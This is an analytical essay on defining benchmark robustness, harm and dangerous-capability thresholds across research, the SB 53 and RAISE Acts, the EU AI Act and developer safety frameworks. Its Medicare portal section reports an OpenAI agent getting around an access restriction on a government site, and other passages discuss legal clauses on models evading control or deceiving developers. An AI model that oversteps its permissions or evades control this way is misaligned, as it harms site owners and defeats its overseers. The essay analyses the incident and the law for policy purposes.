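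In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on three benchmarks. They used another language model to write two new versions of each benchmark, one with synonyms and one with rearranged sentences. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average and rearrangement by 1.64. GPT-5-mini originally scored 80.0% and lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with rearrangement. With a tolerance of 2 points, it was robust to rearrangement but not to synonyms. The smallest model lost nothing under either change, but its original score was only 13.3%.

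Some of the drop may be due to changes in meaning. One question is about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, but the synonym version has "Ladder of necessities". A psychology student who knew the theory might hesitate over that. The term was changed even though the rewriting instructions were to keep technical terms the same.

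Scoring can also make a model look less robust than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions around the questions for each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the 12 versions under a common automatic method, which counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four models tested with both methods also became much more stable, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

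Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. This doesn't contradict Kostić and colleagues, who changed the questions and answer options themselves. The result also depends on what is measured. Human judges checked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, and their verdict was the same under all 12 versions for 73% of the questions overall and 52% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model's average score can therefore be stable while many of its individual answers switch between right and wrong, which matters to a user who asks a question only once.

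A drop in score when questions are reworded can also be evidence about generalisation. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two small models did worse on paraphrased science questions, and suggests that the models may have partly memorised the originals. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) offers a similar explanation for drops on other benchmarks.

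### Choices that need a theory of intelligence

People with rival theories of intelligence can use the word "robust" in the same sense once they have specified the target, the changes and the tolerance. They can often specify these from a purpose alone. They can together establish facts such as the accuracy of an instrument, the cameras a clinic owns and the tools available to an attacker.

Using human perception as the standard also requires someone to decide that people's judgement is what matters. That is reasonable for software that sorts family photographs, but less so for a program that looks for signs of disease that doctors miss. Once that is decided, experiments can show which changes people notice. Testers can also ask fluent speakers whether two wordings of a question mean the same thing, and drop the pairs on which the speakers disagree.

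Testers need a theory of intelligence to decide which changes a system with real understanding would ignore, or to treat a drop in the score as proof that the system lacks understanding. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface patterns of words than on "abstract linguistic competence". A reader could accept all their scores and still reject that conclusion, because people also find some wordings harder than others.

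The same perturbation set can serve both kinds of claim. Kostić and colleagues cite earlier work in which unrelated sentences added to school mathematics problems made models much less accurate. A company whose customers write rambling emails has a practical reason to test for this, whatever theory of intelligence its engineers hold. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason also has to decide whether ignoring distractions is part of reasoning, much as in the dispute over letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet.

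## Harm as an outcome

Suppose a clinic in Thailand uses the program that could not grade poorly lit photographs of eyes, and a patient goes blind because nobody refers her to a specialist. If a doctor used to examine the photographs and would have caught the disease, she is worse off because the clinic switched to the program. If the clinic had never offered eye checks, the program only failed to help her. To decide whether the program harmed her, we need to know what would have happened without it, but we don't seem to need to know whether it is intelligent.

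### Worse off than otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) starts from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an event or action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. The definition covers floods and heart attacks as well as actions, so the cause of a harm does not have to be intelligent.

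One well-known problem with the account is pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him. Another well-known problem is that the account has trouble telling harm from a failure to benefit. If Alice thinks about giving Bob her own clubs but keeps them, he is worse off than if she had given them to him. The account therefore implies that she harmed him, although most people would say that she only failed to do him a favour.

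It can also be unclear which alternative to compare the action with. A patient who has a bad reaction to a drug might compare her condition with what it would have been with no treatment, with a placebo or with the usual drug. The drug may count as harmful on one comparison but not on another. Because of difficulties like these, the philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with concepts that don't have these problems.

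### Two drugs with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues wanted a measure of harm that algorithms could use when making decisions. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. For 100 typical patients, the results are as follows:

| | No treatment | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
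| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| **Total who live** | **50** | **80** | **80** |

The two drugs have the same survival rate, but the second kills 10 people who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues capture the difference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which here is giving no treatment. In simplified notation, the harm is

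h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}, where the sum is over every possible y*

Here a is the action, y is its outcome, and y* is an outcome that the default action, ā, might have produced. U is how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" counts only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so saving one patient does not cancel out killing another.

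If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a patient who dies after taking the second drug has suffered a harm of 0.5, because she had a 50% chance of surviving without it. Since 20% of patients die, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The first drug's expected harm is zero. Its expected benefit is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the second drug, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Someone who cares only about the survival rate would have no reason to prefer either drug, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the first. An algorithm could be made to choose the first drug too by subtracting λh from the value of each outcome, where h is the harm and λ is the extra weight given to it. If λ is 1, the first drug scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

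A clinical trial could not directly reveal the 10 people harmed by the second drug, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The table assumes that the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived and patients who would have died. It would harm nobody if it killed only people who would have died anyway, and 20 out of 100 if it killed only people who would have lived. The survival rate would be 80% in every case. To find out which is true, researchers would need to know something about how the drug works, which requires medical knowledge rather than a theory of intelligence.

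The result also depends on the default. Suppose the second drug were the standard treatment, and a doctor gave 100 patients the first instead. Twenty would die. If the second drug would have saved 80% of those 20, the first drug would have harmed 16 people compared with the standard treatment, but nobody compared with no treatment.

Choosing a default action also helps with the golf club example. Alice would normally keep her own clubs, so she does not harm Bob by keeping them. If she worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the natural default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. When Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve can, Richens and colleagues measure only the direct effect of the theft. They hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, so Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone.

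However, Richens and colleagues do not think we should always measure the direct effect. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose Alice shoots Bob because it is the only way to spare him a slow death by torture. The two stories have the same causal structure, but many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. They therefore use the direct effect for the theft and the total effect for the shooting. They conclude that there is no single answer to whether Alice harmed Bob, since people may be asking about different types of harm.

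### Comparing outcomes with a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. They say that an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their definition of "caused" lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we imagine a different action, which handles Alice's theft in much the same way as before. The default level handles failures to benefit. For example, a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causes and the money may be the same in both places, with only the default differing.

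The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor caused no harm by Richens and colleagues' measure, because she took the default action. Beckers and colleagues think she clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. Richens and colleagues worry about tying harm to a threshold. A thief who takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot has harmed her even though she is still rich. Beckers and colleagues could set the default at the full jackpot, but then the threshold has to change from case to case.

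Beckers and colleagues also apply their definition to a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds, but its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It therefore steers into a safety fence, which injures him. Suppose being uninjured is worth 1 to Bob, hitting the fence 0.5, and hitting the other vehicle 0. If the default is 1, hitting the fence is worse than the default. The second condition also holds, because if we keep fixed the fact that Bob did not hit the other vehicle, he would have been uninjured if the car had not steered into the fence. Under the definition, then, the car harmed Bob.

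In reality, Bob would have hit the other vehicle. Beckers and colleagues therefore distinguish harm from "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have led to something worse. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but was right to do so. Bob may reply that if the car had alerted him instead of steering into the fence, he would have swerved around the vehicle and escaped injury. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. To settle this, people need to know how well Bob drives and which options the manufacturer should have given the car, but they don't need to agree on whether the car is intelligent.

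### Disagreements about values

To apply any of these definitions, we have to decide which outcomes are better and what to compare them with. Beckers and colleagues mention a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. People may disagree about whether this is a harm because they disagree about the appropriate default for comparison. They also describe a program that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. Her family might compare her death with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital might answer that using the program is the best policy, and compare her death only with other outcomes possible under that policy.

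In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a factual claim about causes or statistics "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "This chatbot harms teenagers" is an example. A study might show that teenagers who use it sleep an hour less, but to call this a harm we have to judge that the lost sleep matters more than whatever they gained. Alexandrova thinks scientists can make mixed claims, but should state the value judgements openly, check whether they are controversial and, if so, consult the people affected.

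Judgments about harm depend on values, which is different from depending on a theory of intelligence. Supporters of Chollet's definition of intelligence can agree with supporters of Legg and Hutter's that a patient's death is a serious harm, and can disagree among themselves about euthanasia. Even if researchers proved that intelligence is efficient learning, the family and the hospital would still disagree about the overlooked tumour.

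A theory of minds might matter in deciding who can be harmed, since people disagree about, for example, which animals can suffer. The legal definitions mostly avoid this question by listing the losses that count, such as deaths, injuries and damaged property.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53 imposes duties on companies that train the largest AI models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

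- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed a different definition in 2025 and later replaced it. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses almost the same words as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

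Both laws exclude risks from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This clause in effect sets a baseline, so a model that merely repeats what is in a library book does not count as adding to the danger.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

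- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the draft's definition, a malfunction causes a harm if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form" would not have occurred. The words "in its concrete form" help with some cases of pre-emption. If a faulty machine kills a patient who would have died of a heart attack an hour later, the death would not have happened in the same way without the fault. But the phrase may cover too many cases. A doctor who keeps a dying patient alive for another week changes the concrete form of her death, and nobody would want to say that the doctor caused it.

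*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, even without proof of causation. The draft guidance also suggests ways to judge how serious a harm is, such as whether damage to property exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Officials can apply that figure without a theory of intelligence, even if they disagree about whether it is the right one.

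A breach of fundamental rights need not leave anyone worse off. Suppose a recruitment program rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. An applicant who lacked the necessary qualifications would not have got the job anyway, but the program has still treated her illegally. The Commission's draft would require a report only if such breaches significantly interfered with people's rights on a large scale.

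The OECD uses a similar list but distinguishes incidents from hazards. In the definitions quoted by the European Commission, an "AI incident" leads to actual harm. The harm can be less serious than those in the EU Act, and it includes breaches of laws that protect labour or intellectual property rights. An "AI hazard" is an event in which the development or use of an AI system could cause harm. An official might therefore classify an event as a hazard without showing that it harmed anyone.

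### Clauses that seem to presuppose an actor

Counting deaths does not require a view about what kind of thing an AI system is. Other clauses describe the system as doing something that we normally expect only a person or an animal to do.

| Clause | Where it appears | Does it presuppose an actor? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53, RAISE Act | No |
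| Death or serious harm to health | EU AI Act, OECD | No |
| Breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | EU AI Act, OECD | No, since a company can breach them |
| Expert-level assistance with a weapon | SB 53, RAISE Act | Not necessarily, since a manual can assist someone |
| Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it | SB 53, RAISE Act | Yes |
| Evading the control of the developer or user | SB 53, RAISE Act | Probably |
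| Using deceptive techniques against the developer | SB 53, RAISE Act | Probably |

The deception clause is part of the definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other types of incident all require death, injury or some other harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", but the final law does not require this for deception.

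The clause about crimes is hard to apply when the crime depends on intent. Suppose an AI agent transfers $2 million of its user's money to the wrong account. If a human did the same, it could be theft or a mistake, depending on what the person intended. An official could avoid deciding whether the agent has intentions by asking whether the same steps, taken by a human in the same situation, would prove an intention to steal. Those steps might prove it if they included deleting the record of the transfer.

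It does assume that behaviour is evidence of the same thing in a person and in an AI system. Deleting a record may suggest guilt in a person, but an agent might be following instructions to tidy up old files. The official might have to check whether the agent also deletes records of correct transfers. Using human intelligence tests on language models raised a similar problem.

New York's original definition referred more directly to states of mind. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the definition covered conduct that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human committed it. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) pointed out that someone could argue that AI systems have no mental states and so cannot meet this requirement, and read the phrase "if committed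 by a human" as an attempt to block that argument. The amended law lists particular crimes instead, but the difficulty remains because murder and theft also depend on the offender's state of mind.

"Evading control" is easier to define without reference to a mind. Officials could define it as a model continuing to operate in a way its developer had tried to prevent. "Deceptive techniques" could mean producing outputs that reliably mislead the people monitoring the model. But a faulty thermometer also reliably misleads people, so officials would still need a way to tell deception from error.

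### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. The agent requested information from a portal with aggregated statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the portal denied it access, the agent found a way around the restriction. Australian officials did not believe that the agent had reached anyone's personal medical information.

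OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the Australian authorities until September 10. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed patient records, and said the models "took actions we did not intend". Australia was still investigating in late September.

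On these facts, no patient seems to be worse off. The government has to pay for an investigation it would not otherwise have needed, which can count as a harm on the counterfactual account. But a false alarm could have cost just as much, so the expense does not explain what was wrong with opening the files. The government might even end up better off on balance if the investigation leads officials to fix a weakness before a criminal finds it. Even then, few people would say that the agent had done nothing objectionable.

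One could say instead that a government has an interest in deciding who reads its unpublished files. If the default is that outsiders do not read them, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the agent harmed the government by opening them. If we count only money and patients' privacy, and leave out the cost of the investigation, the agent harmed nobody. The definition does not specify which interests to count, and disagreement about that is again a disagreement about values.

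It may be better to say that the government was wronged, whether or not it was harmed. Someone who sleeps in a neighbour's empty house without permission and leaves it spotless has violated the neighbour's rights, even if the neighbour is no worse off. Legal systems often prohibit such acts without requiring proof of damage.

The legal definitions would probably not treat the breach as a serious harm. It falls far below the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. The agent got around a restriction on a government website, but the reports do not mention it deceiving OpenAI, so the breach does not seem to fit California's deception clause either. The EU's rules on high-risk systems would not have applied to a training exercise involving an Australian website. Even if officials borrowed the EU's definition, they would have trouble finding a death, a serious disruption,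 serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights. The OECD's term "hazard" seems to fit best, because the same behaviour could have exposed private records on another site. If investigators find that it did, this assessment could change.

Officials could also disagree about whether the agent carried out a cyberattack. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both mention cyberattacks, but neither includes the word in its definitions. One official might apply it to any unauthorised access, while another might require an intention to do damage. Under either reading, the breach did too little damage to meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

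### Did the agent do it?

"The agent opened the files" can be a causal claim that the agent's requests made the website release the files, much as rust can make a bridge collapse. People can accept this claim whatever their theory of intelligence.

Describing the agent as an actor adds the claim that it was pursuing a goal. There are good reasons to describe it this way. OpenAI did not intend the access, and the agent tried something else after its first request failed. If we suppose it was trying to get the statistics, we can predict that it might look for another route when blocked. This is close to what Harding and Sharadin mean by "trying", which does not require the system to want anything. Engineers who hope to prevent another breach also need to know what behaviour their training encouraged, which they cannot learn by calling the agent a tool.

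Albanese seems to have gone further. According to bzh.life's Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which draws on Reuters, he described the agent as meeting clear barriers and not accepting a refusal. This could mean only that the agent kept going. We would need more evidence to conclude that it understood it lacked permission and ignored this, because a program can treat an error message as a sign that one method has failed rather than as a prohibition. The agent's written reasoning might help, if it produced any, but people with different theories of intelligence may disagree about whether such text shows understanding.

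Treating the agent as a tool draws attention to the people who used it. OpenAI trained the model, gave it the task and let it reach outside websites. Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, who see language models as a technology for sharing what people know, would have reason to worry that talk of a rogue agent distracts from those choices. A weakness of this view is that most tools do not look for another way in when one is blocked. OpenAI may not have been able to predict the agent's actions as easily as a carpenter can predict a drill's.

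The two views can often coexist. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage it causes, even though the dog acted by itself and nobody has settled what dogs understand. Similarly, a court could hold a company responsible for an AI agent while accepting that the agent chose its own route to the files. The views conflict if the company argues that the agent's independence reduces the company's responsibility, or if a law makes the legal outcome depend on what the agent intended.

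SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two views. Their clause about crimes applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, but the developer must report the incident. An official who thinks of the model as a defective product can therefore enforce that duty, but may still have to decide what a human in the model's place would have intended.

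## Dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds

Companies have to report a serious incident only after something has gone wrong. Many AI developers also have policies for acting earlier, when a model becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. They often call such an ability a "dangerous capability". To apply the term, someone has to judge both what the model can do and how much harm could follow.

### The form of a threshold

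Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's approach as "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a certain level of capability, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds similar capability thresholds in the policies of twelve developers.

When the worry is about what a model could do by itself, the rule has this form:

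If model M can do X, the developer must do Y.

When the worry is about people who might misuse the model, the rule needs more parts:

If M makes people of type P at least u better at X than they would be with baseline B, the developer must do Y.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk. OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High", and even while developing one that reaches "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds are far above those in California's law.

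Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for help with known and with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, which are its reports on new models. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and in April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

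### Which phrases a test can check

For some thresholds, the table separates the parts that a task or measurement could check from the parts that need judgement. The Google DeepMind row paraphrases version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025.

| Threshold | A task or measurement can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Whether people with basic training do better with the model than with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" assistance |
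| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Whether the model completes a whole process "without human intervention" | "highly dangerous", "novel" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Whether the model automates an operation "end-to-end" | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Whether an attack works and whether a person had to step in | "many", "critical systems", "novel strategies" |
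| Anthropic, CB-1 | Whether people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree do better with the model | "significantly help", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Whether a team can manage without a specialist | "functionally substitute", "novel", "world-leading" |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Whether people with limited resources do better in a reference scenario | How much expected harm this adds, and whether it is severe |

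Even the middle column requires some judgement. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and experts have to decide whether the skills are similar enough.

"Significantly" here refers to practical importance, not statistical significance. In a large enough study, an increase in success from 5.0% to 5.1% would be statistically significant but might be too small to matter. Relative increases can also mislead. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance is ten times as high but has risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much damage a success would do. People who agree about intelligence can still disagree about both.

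"Novel" is harder to define because, as with generalisation to new kinds of case, it raises the question of how different something must be from earlier cases to count as new. Defining novelty for the purpose of a particular threshold can avoid some of this difficulty. For instance, if the worry is that existing defences would fail, experts on those defences can judge whether a threat is new in the relevant way without knowing whether the model was creative.

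Anthropic's footnotes make several vague phrases more exact. A "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The "small number" of world-leading specialists could be in the hundreds, and the weapon would have to be capable of causing an event at least comparable to COVID-19. These details make two assessors more likely to agree, though they still have to imagine what such a team could do. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better fit the threat it had in mind, much as Carnap might have revised an explication that was not fruitful enough.

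Numerical thresholds can also make a disagreement harder to see. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. One way to meet Anthropic's is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical level is for a generation of model improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. If automation tripled the speed of progress at both companies, that would meet Anthropic's condition but not OpenAI's. Each company also has to decide how to measure progress. People who think intelligence is efficient learning might count improvements that others would ignore, so the threshold could still depend on a disputed theory of intelligence.

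### Deciding that a model has crossed the line

OpenAI combined tests with judgement in assessing GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Acting before a capability is confirmed lets people with different views of capability agree on what to do. One engineer may think that Astra has the capability and another may doubt it, but both can accept that the evidence does not exclude it. The drawback is that a company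 may delay a model that turns out to be less dangerous than it feared.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but that result was insufficient because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and Astra's training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws. Someone still had to judge whether these results showed that Astra could attack "many" critical systems.

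The threshold may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face breach, although the company still used the existing definition when it classified Astra in September.

A test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a model a simulated network and a 32-step attack to carry out, and the model succeeds if it completes every step. Assessors can agree on whether it did so without deciding whether it understood the network. The criterion is demanding because small chances of failure at each step add up. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each step right and could not retry, it would complete the attack only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). With a 99% chance at each step, it would do so about 72% of the time.

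Completing the simulation is a clear criterion, but the policies are about real networks. If nobody in the simulation is watching for intruders, a model that completes it might still fail against a company whose staff would notice and respond. A model could also fail the simulation at one unusual step that most real attacks would not require. To infer from either result how a model would perform against real networks, testers need to know about computer networks, and a theory of intelligence would be of little use.

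### Uplift needs a baseline

Many thresholds depend on uplift. If p₁ is people's chance of success with the model and p₀ their chance with the alternatives they already have, testers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = p₁ − p₀, ratio = p₁/p₀

Neither formula refers to how the model works. Researchers could use the same formulas to measure the uplift from a textbook or a human tutor. They do have to specify the people, the task and the baseline.

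The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 5% of novices would have succeeded at some task with the tools of 2021, 15% would succeed with today's internet, and 20% would succeed with a new model. The model's uplift is 15 percentage points compared with 2021 but only 5 compared with today. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An earlier baseline makes it harder for a company to excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that competitors' models are already just as helpful. But it also makes uplift harder to test, because researchers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

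Benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a comparison. By 2025, language models outperformed experts on some written biology tests. But as Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, such tests do not measure hands-on skill or show whether a novice can get useful advice from a model and follow it. They therefore ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use language models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

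Four of about 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of about 76 without them (6.6%). The trial provides no evidence that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the true completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would usually not have found a statistically significant difference.

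In a later analysis, the researchers combined results from the individual tasks, which far more people completed. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although a modest benefit fits the data best. The trial does not establish whether even a ratio of 1.4 would count as "significantly" helping.

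The trial is also weak evidence about the uplift from newer models. They may give better advice, and people may have become better at using them. But their higher benchmark scores are not enough to infer a large uplift, because models with good scores did not clearly help novices in 2025. Only a new trial could measure the effect directly. People who disagree about whether the models are intelligent could run it together, though they might predict different results.

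### High-impact capabilities and computing power

The EU's AI Act instead defines "high-impact capabilities" in general-purpose models as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced of these models. Developers must test models that have such capabilities, protect them from theft, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents.

This definition does not mention intelligence, but applying it requires deciding which models are the most advanced. If systems A and B were the two leading models, their order would depend on how their scores were averaged, and a third model might match one but not the other. Officials could avoid choosing an average by counting any model that leads on at least one important measure as most advanced, but they would still have to decide which measures are important.

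A relative definition also does not track danger very well. If every model were harmless, the best ones would still count as having high-impact capabilities. And a model that could help someone build a weapon this year could still do so in five years, even if much better models existed by then and it no longer met the definition. The company thresholds don't have this problem, because they describe what a model can do or help people do.

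The Act makes its definition easier to apply by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the threshold.

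Supporters of Chollet and of Legg and Hutter can all do this calculation and agree on whether the presumption applies. But computing power matters here only as a rough indicator of capability. If developers learned to train equally capable models with half as much computing power, a model that would have been above the limit could fall below it. A better harness can also reveal much more of what a model can do without further training.

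The proxy settles easy cases, but the dispute about intelligence can return when someone questions the presumption. A developer may argue that its model, although above the limit, exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The European Commission may also classify a model below the limit as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria it considers include the number of tasks the model can do without further training and its ability to learn new, distinct tasks. These two criteria resemble rival accounts of intelligence, one as generality and the other as learning, and the Act does not specify how to weigh them against each other.

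Companies don't have to use the law's compute thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, uses these thresholds, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on them.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that is closer to what a model has learned. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on. Its logarithm is

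L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, L would be about 0.69.

Pachocki reports that L fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor models.

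The reasoning behind this proposal depends on a particular theory of intelligence much more than its arithmetic does. Pachocki thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a vast amount of data. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Chen, who ranked prediction first among six definitions of intelligence, might find this reasoning attractive. Someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning would object that a model could predict well only because it had trained on more text. They could still accept the limit as a warning sign if new capabilities had regularly appeared as perplexity fell.

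Pachocki acknowledges that comparing companies is difficult because they use different data. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which competitors cannot test their models on. Models may also divide text into tokens differently. If two models give the same passage the same total probability, but one divides it into 80 tokens and the other into 100, an L of 1.0 for the first corresponds to 0.8 for the second. Companies could solve both problems by agreeing on a shared passage and averaging over its characters instead of its tokens, which requires a convention but no theory of intelligence.

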